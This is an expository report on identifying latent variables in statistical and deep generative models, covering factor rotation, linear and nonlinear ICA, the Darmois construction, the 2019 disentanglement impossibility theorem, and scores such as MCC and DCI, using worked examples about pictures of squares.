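# Identifying latent variables in deep networks and in models of interacting variables

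## What it means to identify a latent variable

A latent variable is a quantity that helps produce a set of data but does not appear in it. Psychologists infer general intelligence from scores on many tests, and economists infer business confidence from surveys. The quantities that are recorded in the data, such as the test scores, are called observed variables. The problem of identification is whether the observed variables determine the latent ones and, if not, how much about the latent ones remains undetermined. Statisticians and econometricians have worked on this problem since at least the 1940s. It has become pressing again in machine learning because deep neural networks (functions with a great many adjustable numbers that are fitted to data) compute internal quantities that nobody has labelled, and researchers want to know whether those quantities correspond to anything in particular.

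### Hidden factors, pictures and learned maps

Suppose a computer program draws pictures of a single square on a black background. Before drawing each picture, it picks three numbers: the horizontal position, p, of the square's centre; half the square's width, r; and the colour, c. It then draws the square and discards the numbers. Someone who receives only the pictures observes thousands of pixel values in each one, but not the three numbers that determine them. Those three numbers are the latent variables, also called factors.

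A generative model produces data in two steps. It draws a vector of latent variables z from some distribution, here z = (p, r, c), and then computes the data from it, x = g(z). The function g is called the mixing function because each pixel may depend on all the latent variables. Many models also add random noise, such as camera grain, so that x = g(z) + ε. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) starts from this noisy form. In one of its examples, from genetics, x holds the activity of each gene in a cell and z holds a few biological processes. Switching on one coordinate of z changes the activity of every gene that takes part in that process.

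Learning works back from an observation x to the latent variables. An encoder is a learned map from x to an estimate ẑ of those variables, and a decoder is a learned version of g. A common way to train the pair is to adjust both until the decoder reproduces the original picture from the encoder's output. This training doesn't use the true p, r and c, so the decoder can reproduce the picture accurately even if ẑ doesn't recover them.

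### The definition, and a simulated coin

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting θ of its parameters. For a generative model, θ covers both the mixing function and the distribution of the latent variables. The model is identifiable if the map from parameters to data distributions is one-to-one, meaning that θ₁ = θ₂ whenever θ₁ and θ₂ give the same distribution over everything observable.

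*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates the definition with two coins. The first is a possibly biased coin whose parameter is its probability of heads. This model is identifiable because different probabilities give different long-run frequencies of heads. The second coin is simulated by a computer, which for each toss draws a hidden number z from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if z is above zero and tails otherwise.

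The simulated coin lands heads when z = μ + σe is above zero, where e is a standard Gaussian. This happens exactly when e is above −μ/σ, which has probability Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. This probability depends only on the ratio of the two parameters. A coin with μ = 1 and σ = 1 lands heads about 84 per cent of the time, and so does a coin with μ = 10 and σ = 10. The model is therefore not identifiable, although the ratio μ/σ is. If the computer printed z itself instead of only heads or tails, both parameters would be identifiable, since a Gaussian's mean and spread can be estimated from its samples.

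*Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (Koopmans, 1949) splits inference into two steps, first from the observations to their distribution, then from that distribution to the parameters of the structure that produced it. It uses the word "identification" only for the second step. For the simulated coin, more tosses make the first step more accurate. The standard error of the frequency of heads is about 0.037 after a hundred tosses and about 0.0037 after ten thousand. More tosses don't help with the second step, because (1, 1) and (10, 10) predict exactly the same frequency.

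Identifiability concerns whether unlimited data would determine the answer, while estimation concerns whether a procedure finds it from the data at hand. Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that identifiability is a property of the model, not of the method used to fit it, so a better algorithm cannot make an unidentifiable model identifiable. Estimation can also fail when a theorem guarantees identifiability, because training may get stuck or need more data than anyone has. As of 2023, Hyvärinen and colleagues knew of no analysis, apart from simulations, of how precisely latent variables can be estimated when the mixing function is a general nonlinear one.

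We may also want to infer the latent value behind a single observation. Suppose one toss comes up heads and we know that μ = σ = 1. Then z was positive, and its average value given heads is about 1.29, but the toss tells us nothing more about z. Under μ = σ = 10 the corresponding average is 12.9. So z stays uncertain even when we know the parameters, and if the parameters aren't identified, its scale isn't fixed either. In the example of the pictures of squares, if there is no noise and g is invertible, knowing g gives the exact p, r and c of every picture. With noise, we can get at most a posterior, a probability distribution over the latent values given the picture. For this reason, "identifying the latent variables" is a slightly loose way of saying identifying the mixing function, or the posterior that follows from it.

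### How much may stay open

Taken strictly, the definition requires too much. No collection of pictures could determine whether position should run from left to right or from right to left, or whether it belongs in the first coordinate or the second. Neither choice matters, but the amount of freedom left over does. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) states the relaxed definition compactly. Let g be the true mixing function, f the encoder, and h = f∘g the resulting function from true factors to learned coordinates. The encoder identifies the factors up to a class of changes if h belongs to that class.

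Four classes recur throughout the subject. In the table, p is the horizontal position of the square's centre, q its vertical position, r half its width and c its colour.

| Class of changes | What the encoder may return | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling | the true factors in another order, each times a non-zero constant | (p, r) becomes (2r, −p) |
| Coordinate-wise invertible change | the true factors in another order, each bent by its own invertible function | (p, r) becomes (4r², p³) |
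| Invertible linear mixing | weighted sums of the factors, from which one can solve back for them | (p, r) becomes (p + r, p − r) |
| Mixing within blocks | factors from the same group in any invertible combination, separate groups kept apart | (p, q) becomes (p + q, p − q), while c stays alone |

Reordering and rescaling is the smallest class, and the other three all contain it. Neither of the next two, coordinate-wise changes and linear mixing, contains the other. A coordinate-wise change distorts the scale but keeps each factor in its own coordinate. For example, 4r², the area of the square, is still a good measure of its size. Linear mixing keeps the scale linear but spreads each factor over several coordinates. Theorems about linear mixing usually also allow a constant shift, and some restrict the class to rotations, the classic ambiguity of linear factor models.

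In the example of linear mixing, p + r and p − r are the positions of the right and left edges of the square. A program that picked two edges and filled in the space between them could draw exactly the same pictures as one that picked a centre and a width. Moran and Aragam give a general test for whether a model allows such an alternative description. They apply an invertible change m to the latent variables and undo it inside the mixing function, so that the data stay the same. The change is an ambiguity of the model if the model permits both the new mixing function and the new distribution of latent variables. Edges can therefore replace centre and width unless some assumption about the mixing function or the distribution of the latent variables rules them out. Much of the theory of identification consists of finding assumptions that rule out alternative descriptions without also ruling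 out the data people care about.

Blocks appear when the assumptions separate some factors but not others. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes block-level recovery as weaker than recovery of single factors but often more realistic. A lemma in *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives a concrete case. The latent variables come from a mixture of Gaussian clouds, each with its own variance along every factor, and the factors are separated by how those variances change from one cloud to another. Suppose the position coordinates p and q both vary twice as much in the second cloud as in the first, while colour, c, varies five times as much. If all the factors are rescaled so that the first cloud is round, p and q still have equal variances in the second. A rotation that mixes p and q therefore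 changes no variance in either cloud, but a rotation that mixes p with c does. The variances thus isolate colour but leave the two position coordinates entangled. For many purposes that is no loss, since position is a natural unit, but it would be a loss if the block had joined position to colour.

### Disentangled representations

A representation is disentangled if each of its coordinates depends on exactly one true factor, and entangled otherwise. In terms of the classes above, Moran and Aragam call ẑ disentangled when it equals the true factors up to reordering and an invertible change to each coordinate. For example, if the program picked centre and width, then (4r², p³) is disentangled and the pair of edges is entangled.

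Terminology varies between papers. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) uses "element-identifiability" to mean disentanglement, and "scale-permutation-identifiability" for the stricter case in which only order and scale remain undetermined. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) applies the same definition of disentanglement to factors that take a few distinct values. For example, if colour is red, green or blue and shape is square or circle, a disentangled code may number the colours in any order, but it may not mix colour with shape.

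Older work called a representation disentangled if its coordinates were statistically independent of one another. Moran and Aragam explain that this meaning has mostly been abandoned because independence turned out not to be enough to identify the true factors. Independence was also the wrong requirement in many settings. If a program that draws squares tended to make the large ones red, size and colour would be correlated, but a representation with one coordinate for each would still be disentangled in the current sense.

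The definition depends on what counts as a "true factor", which can be ambiguous. Joshi and colleagues consider an electrical circuit with four measurable quantities: ambient temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. Resistance depends on temperature through a known law, and V = IR, so only two of the four can vary freely. An encoder that returns only T and I loses no information, because R and V can be calculated from them, but an encoder that returns all four is also returning real quantities. Which list is right depends on what the user wants to do, and inspecting the representation cannot show which it is.

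### The same answer every time, and the right answer

Networks of the same kind, trained on the same data from different random starting points, can be compared without knowing the true factors. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agreement between such networks from recovery of the true factors. A representation is statistically identifiable, up to a class of changes, if any two settings of the network that reach the lowest possible expected loss give representations that differ only by a change in that class. It is structurally identifiable if every such setting gives the latent variables that generated the data, again up to the class. Both definitions include a tolerance, so a representation can be nearly identifiable. The paper proves statistical near-identifiability for the inner layers of a broad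 family of networks.

Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. If two runs each match the truth up to, say, reordering and rescaling, then they match each other up to reordering and rescaling. The converse does not hold. Suppose some feature of the training makes every run settle on the two edges of the square. The runs agree perfectly, but none recovers the centre and width that the program picked. Nelson and colleagues give a more familiar example, fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. Under the usual conditions there is one best slope, and with enough data every analyst will report it, but it describes the straight line nearest to the curve and not the curve itself. Researchers can test on real data whether runs agree with each other, but showing that they agree with the truth requires an assumption about how the data arose, which nobody can check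 directly outside synthetic benchmarks.

Moran and Aragam use "statistical identifiability" to mean recovery of the mixing function and the latent distribution, as opposed to the causal arrows between latent variables. This report always uses the term as Nelson and colleagues do.

### What depends on it in interpretability

The choice of coordinates matters to someone who reads them as an explanation, but not to someone who only wants new pictures of squares. A decoder that works from edges draws squares as well as one that works from centre and width, and both will get the same score on measures of how closely generated data match real data. But if we raise the first coordinate of the edge representation while holding the second fixed, the square moves to the right and grows at the same time. Someone who expected the first coordinate to control only position will conclude that position and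 size are linked, when the link comes from the choice of coordinates. If two models fit equally well but use different factors, we cannot tell from the fit which explanation is right.

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithm inside a trained network, faces a version of the same problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, the function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Many different sub-networks reproduced XOR without error, and the neurons of a single sub-network could be read as logic gates in several consistent ways. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found that both matched the network's internal states perfectly under intervention,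 each in more than one place. More than one explanation can therefore score perfectly on the field's own criteria. These are toy networks, and an exhaustive search is infeasible for a large one, so the result does not measure how bad the ambiguity is in a language model. The same worry applies to sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a language model's activity as a short list of active features, because people read those features as the model's concepts.

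Méloux and colleagues take seriously the reply that an explanation may not need to be unique. It might be good enough if it predicts what the network will do and lets us change that behavior reliably, even if a rival explanation does the same. That seems right for some uses, but it is much less satisfying when we want to know whether a network represents a particular thing at all, because rival explanations may differ on that.

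Interpreting a latent variable takes more than identifiability. Moran and Aragam point out that principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, returns well-defined components that people often cannot interpret. Even a factor with an obvious name can mislead, since "size" may refer to the extent of an object, the bytes in a file or the number of people in a town. Attaching the right meaning requires labels or other information from outside the model.

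## Why the observed data alone do not fix the latent variables

### Rotating Gaussian factors

Factor analysis models each observed variable as a weighted sum of latent variables plus noise. A psychologist might use it to explain scores on twenty tests in terms of a few abilities. The model is x = As + n, where x and s are the vectors of observed and latent variables (s is z in the notation above), the matrix A holds the weights, and n is the noise. In the classical version, the latent variables are independent Gaussians, each with mean zero and variance one.

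For any rotation matrix R, the transpose Rᵀ undoes the rotation, so RᵀR is the identity matrix. A model with new factors s′ = Rs and new weights A′ = ARᵀ therefore produces the same observations as the old one, because A′s′ = ARᵀRs = As. The new factors also have the same distribution as the old ones, because the joint density of k independent standard Gaussians, (2π)^(−k/2) exp(−‖s‖²/2), depends only on the distance ‖s‖ from the origin, which a rotation doesn't change. The rotated model therefore meets every assumption of factor analysis and fits the data exactly as well. Statisticians call this ambiguity factor rotation.

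Suppose that students take a verbal test and a numerical test, that the two scores are uncorrelated standard Gaussians, and that there is no noise. In one model A = I, so each score measures its own ability. In another, rotated by 45 degrees, the factors are s′₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and s′₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2, which we might call general ability and a leaning towards numbers. A student who scores (1, 1) has factor values (1, 1) in the first model, which means one standard deviation above average in each ability. In the second model the same student has factor values (√2, 0), which means √2 standard deviations above average in general ability and no leaning. Both points lie at distance √2 from the origin, so both models give this student the same probability density, about 0.059. The two models also agree on the density of every other pair of scores, so we can't tell which model is right by testing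 more students.

A Gaussian distribution with mean zero is fully described by its variances and covariances. With k observed variables there are k(k + 1)/2 of these, while a square matrix A has k² unknown entries. For ten variables, that is 55 known numbers and 100 unknown ones. The shortfall of 45 equals the number of angles needed to specify a rotation in ten dimensions.

Factor analysis can still be useful despite factor rotation. As Hyvärinen and colleagues note in their 2023 review, someone who only wants to reduce many observed variables to a few dimensions may be content with the right subspace, which the data can determine. The data don't determine which axes to use inside the subspace, and those axes are what people name and interpret.

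### How non-Gaussian factors remove the rotation

Independent component analysis (ICA) keeps the weighted sums and the independence but drops the Gaussian assumption. The basic linear model is x = As, with as many factors as observed variables, an invertible A and no noise. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001), in *Independent Component Analysis*, illustrate it with two independent factors, each uniform between −√3 and √3, with variance one. Many draws of (s₁, s₂) fill a square with sides parallel to the axes. They mix the factors into x₁ = 5s₁ + 10s₂ and x₂ = 10s₁ + 2s₂. The points (x₁, x₂) fill a parallelogram whose edges run in the directions of the columns of A.

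A standard first step is whitening, a linear transformation that makes the variables uncorrelated and gives each a variance of one. Whitening turns the parallelogram back into a square, usually a tilted one. The only remaining unknown is the angle of the tilt, which is visible in the plot. If the factors had been Gaussian, the whitened data would have formed a round cloud that looks the same at every angle, so the plot would not show the angle.

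If the factors are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, the distribution of x determines A and s up to reordering and rescaling. Hyvärinen and colleagues credit this general theorem to Darmois and Skitovich, who proved it in the 1950s, and say it became well known in the ICA field with Comon's 1994 paper. They also give a short proof for factors with smooth densities, which takes only a few lines in two dimensions.

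Suppose we could describe the whitened data by independent factors s₁ and s₂ and also by independent factors y₁ and y₂, where y is s turned through an angle θ. Then s₁ = y₁ cos θ − y₂ sin θ and s₂ = y₁ sin θ + y₂ cos θ. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the logarithms of the densities of s₁ and s₂. The log density of y is ℓ₁(s₁) + ℓ₂(s₂). Because y₁ and y₂ are independent, it must also be a function of y₁ alone plus a function of y₂ alone, so differentiating it once with respect to each gives zero. By the chain rule, this means

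sin θ cos θ · (ℓ₂″(s₂) − ℓ₁″(s₁)) = 0 for all values of s₁ and s₂.

The equation holds if sin θ cos θ is zero. Then θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, and the rotation only swaps the factors or flips their signs. Otherwise ℓ₁″(s₁) must equal ℓ₂″(s₂) for every pair of values. Since s₁ and s₂ vary independently, this requires both second derivatives to be constant, which makes both log densities quadratic and both factors Gaussian. So if at least one of the two factors is non-Gaussian, θ is fixed up to multiples of 90 degrees. The proof doesn't cover uniform factors, because their densities have sharp edges, but the more general theorem of Darmois and Skitovich does.

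When several factors are Gaussian, ICA still recovers the non-Gaussian ones separately, but it recovers the Gaussian ones only as arbitrary mixtures of one another. This is an example of recovery up to mixing within a block. The data never determine the factors' order or scale, because x doesn't change if we double a factor and halve its column of A, or if we reorder the factors and their columns together.

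We can use the same asymmetry to find the factors. By the central limit theorem, sums of independent variables tend towards a Gaussian, so a mixture of factors usually looks more Gaussian than the factors do. We can search for the directions in which the whitened data look least Gaussian. A simple measure of non-Gaussianity is the excess kurtosis, E[y⁴] − 3 for a variable y with mean zero and variance one. It is zero for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform variable. For a mixture y = q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ of independent factors, with q₁² + q₂² = 1 to keep the variance at one, it equals q₁⁴κ₁ + q₂⁴κ₂, where κ₁ and κ₂ are the excess kurtoses of the two factors.

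If both factors are uniform, the excess kurtosis along a direction 15 degrees from the first factor is −1.05. At 30 degrees it is −0.75. At 45 degrees q₁⁴ and q₂⁴ are both ¼, which gives −0.6, the closest value to a Gaussian's. Beyond 45 degrees it falls, returning to −1.2 at 90 degrees, where only the second factor contributes. Maximising the absolute value therefore finds the original axes, up to order and sign. The FastICA algorithm does this search by repeating a simple update, and in the example of Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja it converged to one of the axes after two updates.

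Kurtosis can identify the factors in theory, but it can be hard to estimate. A single value of 10 in a sample of a thousand adds 10⁴/1000 = 10 to the average of y⁴, so the estimated excess kurtosis is at least 7 whatever the other 999 values are. One bad measurement can send the search in the wrong direction. Other measures of non-Gaussianity are less sensitive to outliers, and the problem disappears with unlimited data from the model.

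### The Darmois construction

Weighted sums are a poor model of pictures. As a square moves to the right, the brightness of a given pixel stays at zero until the edge arrives, then jumps, and drops again when the square has passed. Nonlinear ICA therefore replaces As by g(s), where g may be any smooth, invertible function. This adds an unavoidable ambiguity. If s₁ and s₂ are independent, so are s₁³ and s₂³, and we cannot tell from the data which scale is the original one. Independence could therefore at best recover each factor up to such a coordinate-wise change.

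The observed data alone do not fix the latent variables, and Darmois gave the essential construction in 1952. Suppose that a square's centre p and half-width r are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that we observe only its left edge, L = p − r, and its right edge, R = p + r. These are weighted sums of two uniform factors, so linear ICA would recover p and r. The edges don't qualify as factors because they aren't independent. When L is 0, R can be anywhere from 0 to 2, but when L is 0.9, R must lie between 0.9 and 1.1.

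If g may be nonlinear, we can remove this dependence in two steps. First, we replace the left edge L with its rank y₁, the fraction of squares whose left edge lies further to the left. This amounts to applying the cumulative distribution function of L to L itself. For any continuous variable, the result is uniform between 0 and 1, so half of all squares have a rank below 0.5 and a tenth have a rank below 0.1.

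We then replace the right edge by its rank among squares *with the same left edge*, and call this rank y₂. Ranking within each group removes the difference in range, so y₂ is uniform between 0 and 1 whether the left edge is at 0 or at 0.9. Knowing the left edge therefore gives no information about y₂, so y₁ and y₂ are independent.

The two ranks determine the square, because we can convert y₁ back into a left edge and then use that edge to convert y₂ back into a right edge. A program could therefore draw y₁ and y₂ as independent uniform numbers, convert them into edges and produce every square exactly as often as the original program did. But y₁ and y₂ aren't the centre and the half-width. A square with centre 0.7 and half-width 0.2 has edges at 0.5 and 0.9, and its ranks are (0.875, 0.4). If we increase the half-width to 0.4 and keep the centre fixed, the ranks become (0.755, 0.571). Changing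 one true factor changes both coordinates, so the coordinates are entangled even though they are independent.

With more variables the recipe continues in the same way, ranking each observed variable among the cases that agree on all the earlier ones:

yᵢ = P(Xᵢ ≤ xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

In 1999 Hyvärinen and Pajunen extended the result. They showed how to take any set of independent uniform variables and one further variable, and construct from them a new variable that is independent of the whole set. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja compare this to Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which makes a list of vectors perpendicular by treating them one at a time. Nonlinear ICA therefore always has a solution, but it has infinitely many. We could have started with the right edge instead of the left, or first replaced the two edges by any invertible function of them, and each choice generally gives different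 factors.

One consequence, which *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls absurd, is that any observed variable could count as an independent component if independence were the only criterion. In the example, y₁ is the left edge on a different scale. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, add that the recipe works even if the true factors are dependent. If p and r had been strongly correlated, ranking would still have produced two independent uniform numbers. So finding independent components with a flexible method isn't evidence that independent factors generated the data.

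Knowing the distributions of the true factors doesn't help either. We can give a uniform variable any continuous distribution by applying a suitable increasing function to it, and applying such a function to each coordinate separately keeps the coordinates independent. We could therefore give y₁ and y₂ the exact distributions of the true factors, and they would still be entangled. This means we can't tell from the shape of a coordinate's distribution whether it is a mixture, as we could in linear ICA.

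An argument by Lin, recounted by Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, helps explain why linearity makes so much difference. Independence of the factors puts conditions on how the log density of the data curves at each point. In the linear model, one matrix A has to satisfy these conditions everywhere, and two points can be enough to solve for it. A smooth nonlinear function also behaves like a matrix near any point, but the matrix changes from place to place, so each new point adds unknowns as well as conditions.

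### A symmetry among the latent variables

The Darmois construction needs as many latent variables as observed ones. Pictures of squares have thousands of pixels but only three factors, so the construction doesn't directly supply false factors for them, as *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) points out. A different construction does supply them, because it changes only the latent variables, not the pixels.

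It uses an invertible map m that moves individual points around but leaves the distribution of the factors as a whole unchanged. By Moran and Aragam's test, every such m is an ambiguity when g may be any invertible function, since the new mixing function can undo m before applying g. A rotation of Gaussian factors is such a map. To get one for other independent factors, we turn them into Gaussians, rotate, and turn them back. Gresele and colleagues call the result the "rotated-Gaussian" map. It has five steps:

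1. Apply to each factor its own cumulative distribution function Fᵢ. Each becomes uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Apply Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function, to each. They are now independent standard Gaussians.
3. Rotate. They remain independent standard Gaussians.
4. Apply Φ to each, which makes them uniform again.
5. Apply each Fᵢ⁻¹, which restores the original distributions.

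When two factors are uniform between 0 and 1, like the centre and half-width above, steps 1 and 5 do nothing. Step 2 takes the point (0.841, 0.841) to (1, 1), a 45-degree rotation takes that to (√2, 0), and step 4 gives (0.921, 0.5). If the first factor drops to 0.5 and the second stays at 0.841, the Gaussian values are (0, 1), the rotation gives (0.707, 0.707), and step 4 gives (0.760, 0.760). Changing one true factor again changes both new coordinates, although the new pair has exactly the same distribution as the old.

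If the factors are already Gaussian, the steps before and after the rotation cancel and m is ordinary factor rotation. For other distributions m is nonlinear, so the alternative mixing function is nonlinear even when the original one is a matrix. This is why non-Gaussian factors are identifiable in linear ICA, which allows only matrices as mixing functions, but not when any mixing function is allowed.

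Hyvärinen and colleagues observe that variational autoencoders (encoder–decoder pairs whose latent variables follow a distribution fixed in advance) and generative adversarial networks (generators trained against a network that learns to tell their output from real data) usually assume that the latent variables are independent Gaussians. This adds the original rotation problem to the nonlinear one. A decoder of the same size can produce the same images from rotated latent variables. If the original decoder's first layer multiplies the latent vector by a weight matrix W, replacing W with WRᵀ undoes a rotation R.

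### The impossibility theorem of 2019

In the late 2010s several groups proposed variational autoencoders that were meant to learn disentangled representations from unlabelled pictures. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, answered with a theorem and with an experiment on more than 12,000 trained models. Their Theorem 1 concerns d > 1 latent variables that are independent and have a density. It states that there are infinitely many invertible maps m from the range of the factors to itself with two properties:

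- m(s) has the same joint distribution as s;
- ∂mᵢ/∂sⱼ is non-zero for every i and j, at almost every point.

The second property means that changing any one of the old factors changes all of the new ones. Locatello and colleagues call such a pair of representations completely entangled.

The proof uses the five steps above. The matrix Q in the third step must be orthogonal (it preserves lengths) and have no zero entries, because a rotation of only two of a square's three factors would leave the third factor unchanged. Locatello and colleagues take Q = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a vector of length one. Its first entry is √α, for some α between 0 and ½, and its remaining entries are equal. With three factors and α = ⅓, for example, Q has ⅓ in each diagonal position and −⅔ everywhere else. By the chain rule, ∂mᵢ/∂sⱼ is Qᵢⱼ multiplied and divided by slopes of the one-variable functions in the other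 steps. Those slopes are non-zero almost everywhere, so the derivative is too. Each value of α gives a different map, so the family is infinite.

Suppose a method learns only from pictures and returns a representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to s. By the theorem, a second generative model with factors m(s) produces the same pictures with the same probabilities. If the second model were the true one, the method would receive the same data and return the same representation, which is entangled with respect to m(s). The method must therefore fail for at least one of the two models. This holds even if the pictures are noisy, because the second model can undo m and then add noise exactly as the first one does.

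So the theorem rules out any method that recovers the factors from x alone for every generative model with independent continuous factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) stresses that unlimited data wouldn't help. It contrasts this with supervised learning, where even a simple method that copies the labels of the nearest examples converges on the right answer as the data grow.

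The formal statement is narrower than the usual summary, that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. It does not cover factors that take only a few distinct values, such as shape, because they have no density. It also does not cover correlated factors, although Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for them. The Darmois construction supports that expectation, since it produces independent coordinates from dependent factors too. Gresele and colleagues conclude from it that no fixed distribution over the latent variables, independent or otherwise, is enough to identify them when the observations are independent draws from one distribution.

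Locatello and colleagues wrote that their result might not surprise readers who knew the literature on causality or ICA, where it was already known that infinitely many generative models can share one distribution of x. They cited Hyvärinen and Pajunen's 1999 paper for similar results. They claimed as their main novelty the explicit construction of two latent spaces that are completely entangled with each other, including for distributions, such as the uniform, that change under rotation. Hyvärinen and colleagues, who work on ICA, describe the theorem as "a slight variation" on Darmois's 1952 construction.

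Darmois's construction already shows that independence doesn't single out the true factors. But the 2019 version of this result is more convenient for deep generative models because it works with any number of pixels and with noise. It also stated the problem in terms of the representations that people were then training networks to learn.

### What the theorem leaves open

The impossibility argument fails if we have reason to exclude one of the two generative models in each pair. Linear ICA, the standard example, assumes that a matrix A mixes the latent variables. This excludes the alternatives with nonlinear mixing functions, so it recovers the latent variables without labels. Extra observations can also exclude alternatives. A second model that reproduces the distribution of single pictures may still fail to reproduce how pictures change over time or vary with a label.

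Locatello and colleagues describe this as a need for inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others) "both on models and data sets". A bias in the model, such as a training penalty or a network architecture, makes learning settle on one of the many solutions that fit equally well. By itself, this can give only statistical identifiability. Structural identifiability also requires the process that generated the data to have the structure that the model's bias favors.

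For some data, a preference for simple explanations may well rule out the alternative factors as contrived, but that preference is an assumption about the world that has to be added to the data. The rotated-Gaussian map of uniform factors, for example, passes through Φ and its inverse, and a decoder that has to undo this could easily be more complicated than the original. The 2020 commentary also notes that real generative processes may have structure that the theorem doesn't take into account, and that some methods may naturally converge on the true factors. But simplicity can't choose between rotations of Gaussian factors, because the competing decoders are equally simple.

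A preference of this kind succeeded in an early experiment reported by Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja. A small random neural network with 30 hidden units turned eight independent non-Gaussian factors into 20 observed variables, with a little noise added. Linear ICA recovered the factors badly, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.7 decibels, so the signal was only about 1.2 times as strong as the error. The researchers then fitted a nonlinear model, also a small neural network, by a Bayesian method that penalises needless complexity. At first they treated the factors as Gaussian, which left a rotation undetermined, and they used linear ICA to determine it. That raised the ratio to 13.2 decibels. Further training with non-Gaussian factors raised it to 17.3 decibels, a signal more than fifty times as strong as the error.

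The entangled alternatives also existed for these data, but the fitting procedure didn't arrive at one. The conditions were favourable, since the researchers knew the number of factors and had generated the data with a network much like the one they fitted.

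## How recovery of latent variables is measured

The researchers in that experiment could calculate a signal-to-noise ratio because they had generated the factors themselves. Most tests of identification methods work this way. We draw the factors, compute data from them, train an encoder on the data alone, and compare its output with the factors. A useful comparison ignores the changes that a theorem allows, such as reordering, and detects the ones it rules out. The common scores ignore different changes, so the same encoder can do well on one and badly on another.

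Suppose two factors, z₁ and z₂, are both standard Gaussians, and an encoder returns two learned coordinates, or codes, c₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and c₂ = z₁ + 2z₂. Each code depends on both factors, so the representation is entangled. But it loses no information, since z₁ = (2c₁ − c₂)/3 and z₂ = (2c₂ − c₁)/3.

### Correlating, matching and averaging

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average correlation between factors and codes after the best one-to-one matching. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) writes it out as an algorithm:

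1. Calculate the correlation between every factor and every code across the samples, and drop the sign.
2. Pair each factor with a different code so that the paired correlations have the largest possible sum. The Munkres algorithm, also called Hungarian matching, finds this pairing without trying them all.
3. Average the paired correlations.

If z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated, c₁ has variance 4 + 1 = 5. Its correlation is 2/√5 ≈ 0.894 with z₁ and 1/√5 ≈ 0.447 with z₂, and these values are swapped for c₂. The best pairing matches z₁ with c₁ and z₂ with c₂, which gives an MCC of 0.89.

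Correlation doesn't depend on scale, and the pairing makes the order of the codes irrelevant, so MCC is 1 when the codes are the factors reordered and rescaled. It falls when an encoder transforms a factor nonlinearly. The codes z₁³ and z₂³ are disentangled, but the correlation between a standard Gaussian and its cube is 3/√15 ≈ 0.77, so they get a lower MCC than the entangled pair. A variant based on Spearman's correlation first replaces each value with its rank. It gives the cubes a score of 1, and its score doesn't change when any increasing or decreasing function is applied to each coordinate.

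Some papers use the name MCC for other calculations. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains a small neural network to predict each factor from each code, records the share of variance it explains, and takes the best code for each factor. This gives 0.80 for our entangled pair, the square of 0.894. It can also use the same code for two factors, which the matching step in the standard version rules out. MCCs from different papers therefore may not be comparable.

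### Predicting the factors from the codes

A linear probe is a linear regression that predicts the factors from all the codes together. Its R² is one minus the ratio of the squared prediction error to the squared variation of the factors around their means. For the entangled pair, R² is 1 because the formulas that recover z₁ and z₂ are linear. Any invertible linear mixing of the codes leaves R² unchanged, so R² can't be used to distinguish a disentangled code from a linearly mixed one. It suits theorems that guarantee only linear recovery. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) accordingly uses MCC for its claim about single factors and R² for its claim about a subspace.

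Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, examined how a probe makes its predictions as well as how accurate they are. In their framework, DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness), they train one regressor per factor and record how important each code is to that regressor. For a linear regressor on standardised data, the importance is the absolute value of the weight. Each code's importances are divided by their sum, and its disentanglement is one minus the entropy of the resulting shares, with logarithms taken to the base of the number of factors. A code scores 1 if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score, DCI-D, is the average of these scores weighted by each code's total importance, so codes that no regressor uses don't count.

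In the example, z₁ depends on c₁ and c₂ with weights ⅔ and −⅓, and z₂ depends on them with weights −⅓ and ⅔. The absolute weights on c₁, divided by their sum, are therefore ⅔ and ⅓. Their entropy is 0.918 bits, so the disentanglement of c₁ is 1 − 0.918 ≈ 0.08, and c₂ has the same value. The pair of codes therefore scores close to the minimum of 0 on DCI-D, although its MCC is 0.89.

Completeness applies the same calculation in the other direction, and falls when several codes encode the same factor. Informativeness depends on the probe's prediction error. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) shows that if there are as many codes as factors, all three scores equal 1, and the probe is linear, then the codes are the factors up to order and sign, once both are standardised. If the probe is instead nonlinear and invertible, the codes are the factors up to order and an invertible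 change to each. This second result requires an importance measure that is zero only when the probe doesn't use the code, and some popular measures lack that property.

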